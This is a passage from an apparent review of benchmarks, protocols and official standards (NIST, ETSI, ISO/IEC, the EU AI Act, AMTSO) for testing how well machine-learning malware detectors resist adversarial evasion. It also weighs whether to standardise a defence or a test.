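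The shared test has brought image researchers closer to a common defence, since nearly all the leading entries in that category use adversarial training. Even these models lose much of their accuracy under attack, but the test lets researchers tell whether a new version is better than the last one.

Ponte and colleagues modelled EXE-Bench's robustness score on this work and hope that their benchmark will become a similar standard for Windows malware.

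### Why the image test doesn't carry over to programs

RobustBench's limit on pixel changes has no accepted counterpart for programs. Researchers have limited attackers by bytes, features, code fragments and queries, but cannot convert one limit into another. Adding one library, for example, might change a single feature of an app or a hundred. Rankings by bytes and by features could therefore differ, with no obvious reason to prefer either.

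The kinds of change an attacker knows how to make matter more than the amount of change. McFadden and colleagues allowed all the attackers in each comparison the same changes, so that differences in success would come from their strategies. They acknowledge that their success rates, based on 379,680 attack evaluations, apply only to those changes and the dataset they used. Finding the strongest set of changes remains an open problem. A version of AutoAttack for malware would need an agreed list of changes, which its maintainers would have to extend whenever someone found a new change.

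Testers would also have to check that altered programs still run. Ling and colleagues found that most published attacks on Windows detectors guaranteed only that the altered file kept a valid format. They named eight attacks whose developers had also tested whether the altered malware still worked. A leaderboard that counted broken files as evasions would make every detector look worse than it is, probably some more than others.

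RobustBench, the image leaderboard, doesn't normally accept models whose gradients are zero or whose output is random, because standard attacks give misleading results for them. This rule would exclude some leading malware detectors, including tree ensembles such as EMBER's and detectors that use smoothing over random copies. A malware benchmark has to include such detectors, so it needs attacks that work on all of them.

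Malware test data also ages much faster than image test data. A photograph of a cat taken in 2009 can still fairly test whether a classifier recognises cats. Huynh and colleagues write that the mix of malware families changes substantially within months, yet researchers still use Drebin's apps, collected up to 2012, and EMBER's 2018 dataset, collected up to 2017. Replacing old data makes a test more realistic but breaks the comparison with earlier results. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček chose EMBER's 2018 model as their main benchmark because so much earlier research had used it, although they found it much easier to evade than newer detectors.

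Malware researchers must also agree on a false positive rate, which image researchers don't need to do when they measure plain accuracy. The ELSA competition allowed 1%, Huang and colleagues used 0.5%, and Huynh and colleagues want at most 0.1%. Lower rates are closer to what operators need but harder to measure. ELSA tested each detector on 5,000 harmless apps, so a rate of 0.1% would mean five false alarms, and chance alone could easily make that three or eight. A reliable test at this rate needs tens of thousands of harmless programs.

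Ling and colleagues note that security companies usually treat such collections as private property and seldom release them. Some public datasets are large but incomplete for this purpose. According to Huynh and colleagues' comparison, SOREL-20M describes 20 million Windows files and includes about 10 million malicious ones, but its makers disarmed them so that they can't run. Researchers can extract features from these files but can't use them directly to test whether altered malware still works. MalDICT has 5.5 million samples but no harmless programs, so researchers can't use it to measure false alarms.

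### Proposals for a common protocol

Huynh and colleagues call their proposal the Robust Malware Evaluation Protocol. It has five parts:

1. Train on older files and test on newer ones, so that the results reflect drift.
2. Report how much malware the detector catches at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less.
3. Report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account how rare malware is.
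4. Report results separately for evasive or packed files, where a dataset has them.
5. Complete a checklist for practical use, covering speed, acceptable false alarms, frequency of updates, explanations and privacy.

They also ask researchers to state which version of a feature format they used. Their example for the checklist is a detector that takes less than 10 milliseconds per file and raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files.

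The protocol would make ordinary detection results much easier to compare, but it is weaker on evasion because it does not specify what attackers may change, how much they know or how many queries they may make. The evasive files in its main example, EMBER2024, got past antivirus products when they first appeared, but nobody designed them to evade the detector being tested. A detector could therefore do well on them and still fail against an attack aimed at it.

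Huynh and colleagues conclude that EMBER2024 is the only public benchmark to meet all five requirements. That is too generous, because a dataset alone can't meet requirements that each operator has to check. EXE-Bench specifies the attacks that this protocol leaves out, but sets most detectors to a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the protocol's limit. Nobody appears to have combined the protocol with EXE-Bench.

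In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of reliable benchmarks as a problem for the whole field. Researchers make different assumptions, so their results are "routinely incomparable". Vassilev and colleagues want those who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and to plot its accuracy against its robustness. The plot is enough to choose between two defences only when one is better on both measures.

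The figures that Incer and colleagues reported for their two sets of trees illustrate this. The ordinary trees caught 74.6% of unaltered malware and the monotone trees 61.9%, with similar rates of false alarms. Suppose that added content always gets malware past the ordinary trees and never past the monotone ones. If a share $q$ of all malware contains such content, the monotone trees catch more when

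$$74.6\,(1-q) < 61.9, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 17\%.$$

An operator who expects evasive additions in 5% of malware should choose the ordinary trees, and one who expects them in 30% should choose the monotone trees, even if both accept the same test results. Nobody has measured this share, $q$, in the field, and it probably differs between operators and changes when attackers learn which defence is in use. Operators could therefore disagree about the best defence even if they had a perfect benchmark.

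### What the official texts contain

NIST's report, the most detailed official text on evasion, lists three classes of defence that have proved resilient and may be useful: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically how a model behaves over a range of inputs. However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and takes a lot of computation, smoothing certifies only some inputs, and formal verification doesn't yet scale well to large networks.

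The list is cautious because many proposed defences have failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers broke 10 methods for detecting evasive inputs in one study and 13 defences in another. They also cite a proof that detecting such inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a second detector is not an easy solution. They conclude that building models that resist evasion and stay accurate remains an open problem.

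Much of this advice comes from research on images. The smoothing that NIST describes certifies robustness within a straight-line distance, which has no clear meaning for a program. Monotone models are not among the three classes of defence. The report explains that altered programs must keep working and that security data calls for very low error rates, but it makes no recommendation for malware detectors based on these points.

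NIST calls the report voluntary guidance, and the report deliberately leaves open how an organisation should choose a system. NIST has also planned a set of security controls for organisations that use predictive AI, a category that would include malware detectors. The controls build on the report and on the agency's general catalogue for information systems.

The European standards body ETSI has published a baseline for all AI systems, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which became a European Standard in December 2025. An earlier version, announced in April, had 13 principles and 72 more specific provisions, spread over five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). The principles cover tasks such as assessing threats, documenting data and models, testing, and installing security updates. A vendor could follow them with any of the model classes in the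 experiments above. The scope statement expressly includes systems with deep neural networks but doesn't mention tree ensembles.

ETSI discusses particular techniques in separate technical reports, which impose no requirements. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) sorts defences against evasion into those that improve the model and those that work with any model. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) groups test attacks by how much the attacker knows. Several of these attacks, such as rotating or shifting the input, make sense for images but not for programs. The report also describes ways to measure how many of a neural network's units a test activates, which can't be used on a tree ensemble.

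ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing robustness, comes closer to a defined test, but it covers only neural networks. Its first part (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second (2023) explains how to use formal methods. Users have to state the property they want to prove and the range of inputs it should cover. For malware, they would first have to decide which changes to a program belong in that range, and researchers disagree about that.

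The EU's AI Act has more force because it is a law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly mentions evasion, and providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't specify these measures or set a minimum success rate, and it leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

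Article 15 probably doesn't apply to ordinary malware detectors. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but aren't binding. Antivirus software doesn't clearly fit any other use on the list. Guidance on the Act may still help vendors who want to follow it voluntarily. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, devotes a chapter of its cybersecurity guideline to measures against adversarial attacks.

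The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus vendors and testing laboratories, is the only body in this group that deals specifically with malware. Its testing standard governs how laboratories conduct and report public tests, and requires them, for example, to publish a test plan and give vendors a chance to comment. These rules make tests fairer and more transparent, but they don't require laboratories to include altered malware, and they don't set a detection rate that products must reach.

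| Text | Defence against evasion | Test | Pass mark | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST report | Three classes, all with limits | Recommends attacks adapted to the defence | None | Voluntary, all AI |
| ETSI baseline | None prescribed | Asks for testing as part of a process | None | AI systems in general |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | None | Methods for assessing robustness | Chosen by the user | Neural networks |
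| AI Act, Article 15 | "Measures", unspecified | None specified | "Appropriate" level | High-risk AI, probably not antivirus |
| AMTSO standard | None | Rules for running any product test | None | Anti-malware tests |

None of these texts would allow a buyer to say that one malware detector meets a standard for resisting evasion and another doesn't.

### Whether to standardise a defence or a test

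Supporters of a common defence can point to cryptography, where experts publish a method, spend years trying to break it, and then recommend it to everyone. Li and colleagues hope for malware detectors with guarantees as rigorous as those in cryptography. Ling and colleagues say that certified robustness would help customers of cloud-based malware detection judge what they are paying for. A common defence would also help small vendors that can't afford their own research team.

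The main objection to a standard detector is that attackers could study its published design, and an evasion that worked on one product might work on many others. A published cipher remains secure because each user has a secret key, but most learned detectors have nothing equivalent. Li and colleagues therefore advise defenders to keep their features secret, for example by choosing them at random. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes an existing defence, StratDef, that takes this idea further by choosing strategically among several models, so attackers are less sure which one they face. Another defence, MalProtect, looks for signs that somebody is sending queries to find an evasion.

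The evidence only partly supports this objection. Wrong guesses about the target made McFadden and colleagues' attacks on Android detectors less successful, but most still evaded detection. Secrecy is also hard to maintain for a product that runs on customers' computers.

The objection is even weaker against a proven guarantee. Publishing a monotone detector doesn't help an attacker who can only add content. A standard could require detectors to be monotone without prescribing the features or the training data, but it would have to state that it covers only evasion by adding content.

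Other companies could use the scrambling method from Gmail's file-type model with their own secret keys, which is another way to publish a design without giving attackers the exact target. But Google's researchers tested the method only on identifying file types. Recognising malware is harder, and the scrambling may impair it more.

Most concrete proposals are for common tests. Ling and colleagues want a shared platform with datasets, detectors and attacks, Huynh and colleagues propose a protocol, and Vassilev and colleagues call for standard benchmarks. Common tests let vendors use different defences and change them when attackers adapt. They would also give researchers the comparable results they need before they could reasonably agree on a defence.

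Vendors can train their detectors on the attacks in a fixed test. Detectors hardened against one attack have often failed against another, so a good score might be little evidence of robustness. One remedy is to keep the test attacks secret. In a 2019 challenge organised by researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Li and colleagues' defence won although they had no information about the attack. Another remedy is to fix the permitted changes, the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries and the false positive rate, and let anyone submit a stronger attack within those rules.

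*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* argues that a more practical measure is how much harder a defence makes it to attack real systems. This fits how operators think about security, since a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure the attacker's effort.

Independent laboratories that already test antivirus products could try to run such tests. They have recent malware and access to complete products, which most academic researchers lack. They would have to create working malware designed to evade the products, keep it from escaping, and publish enough about their methods for others to check the results, but not enough to give criminals a usable attack.
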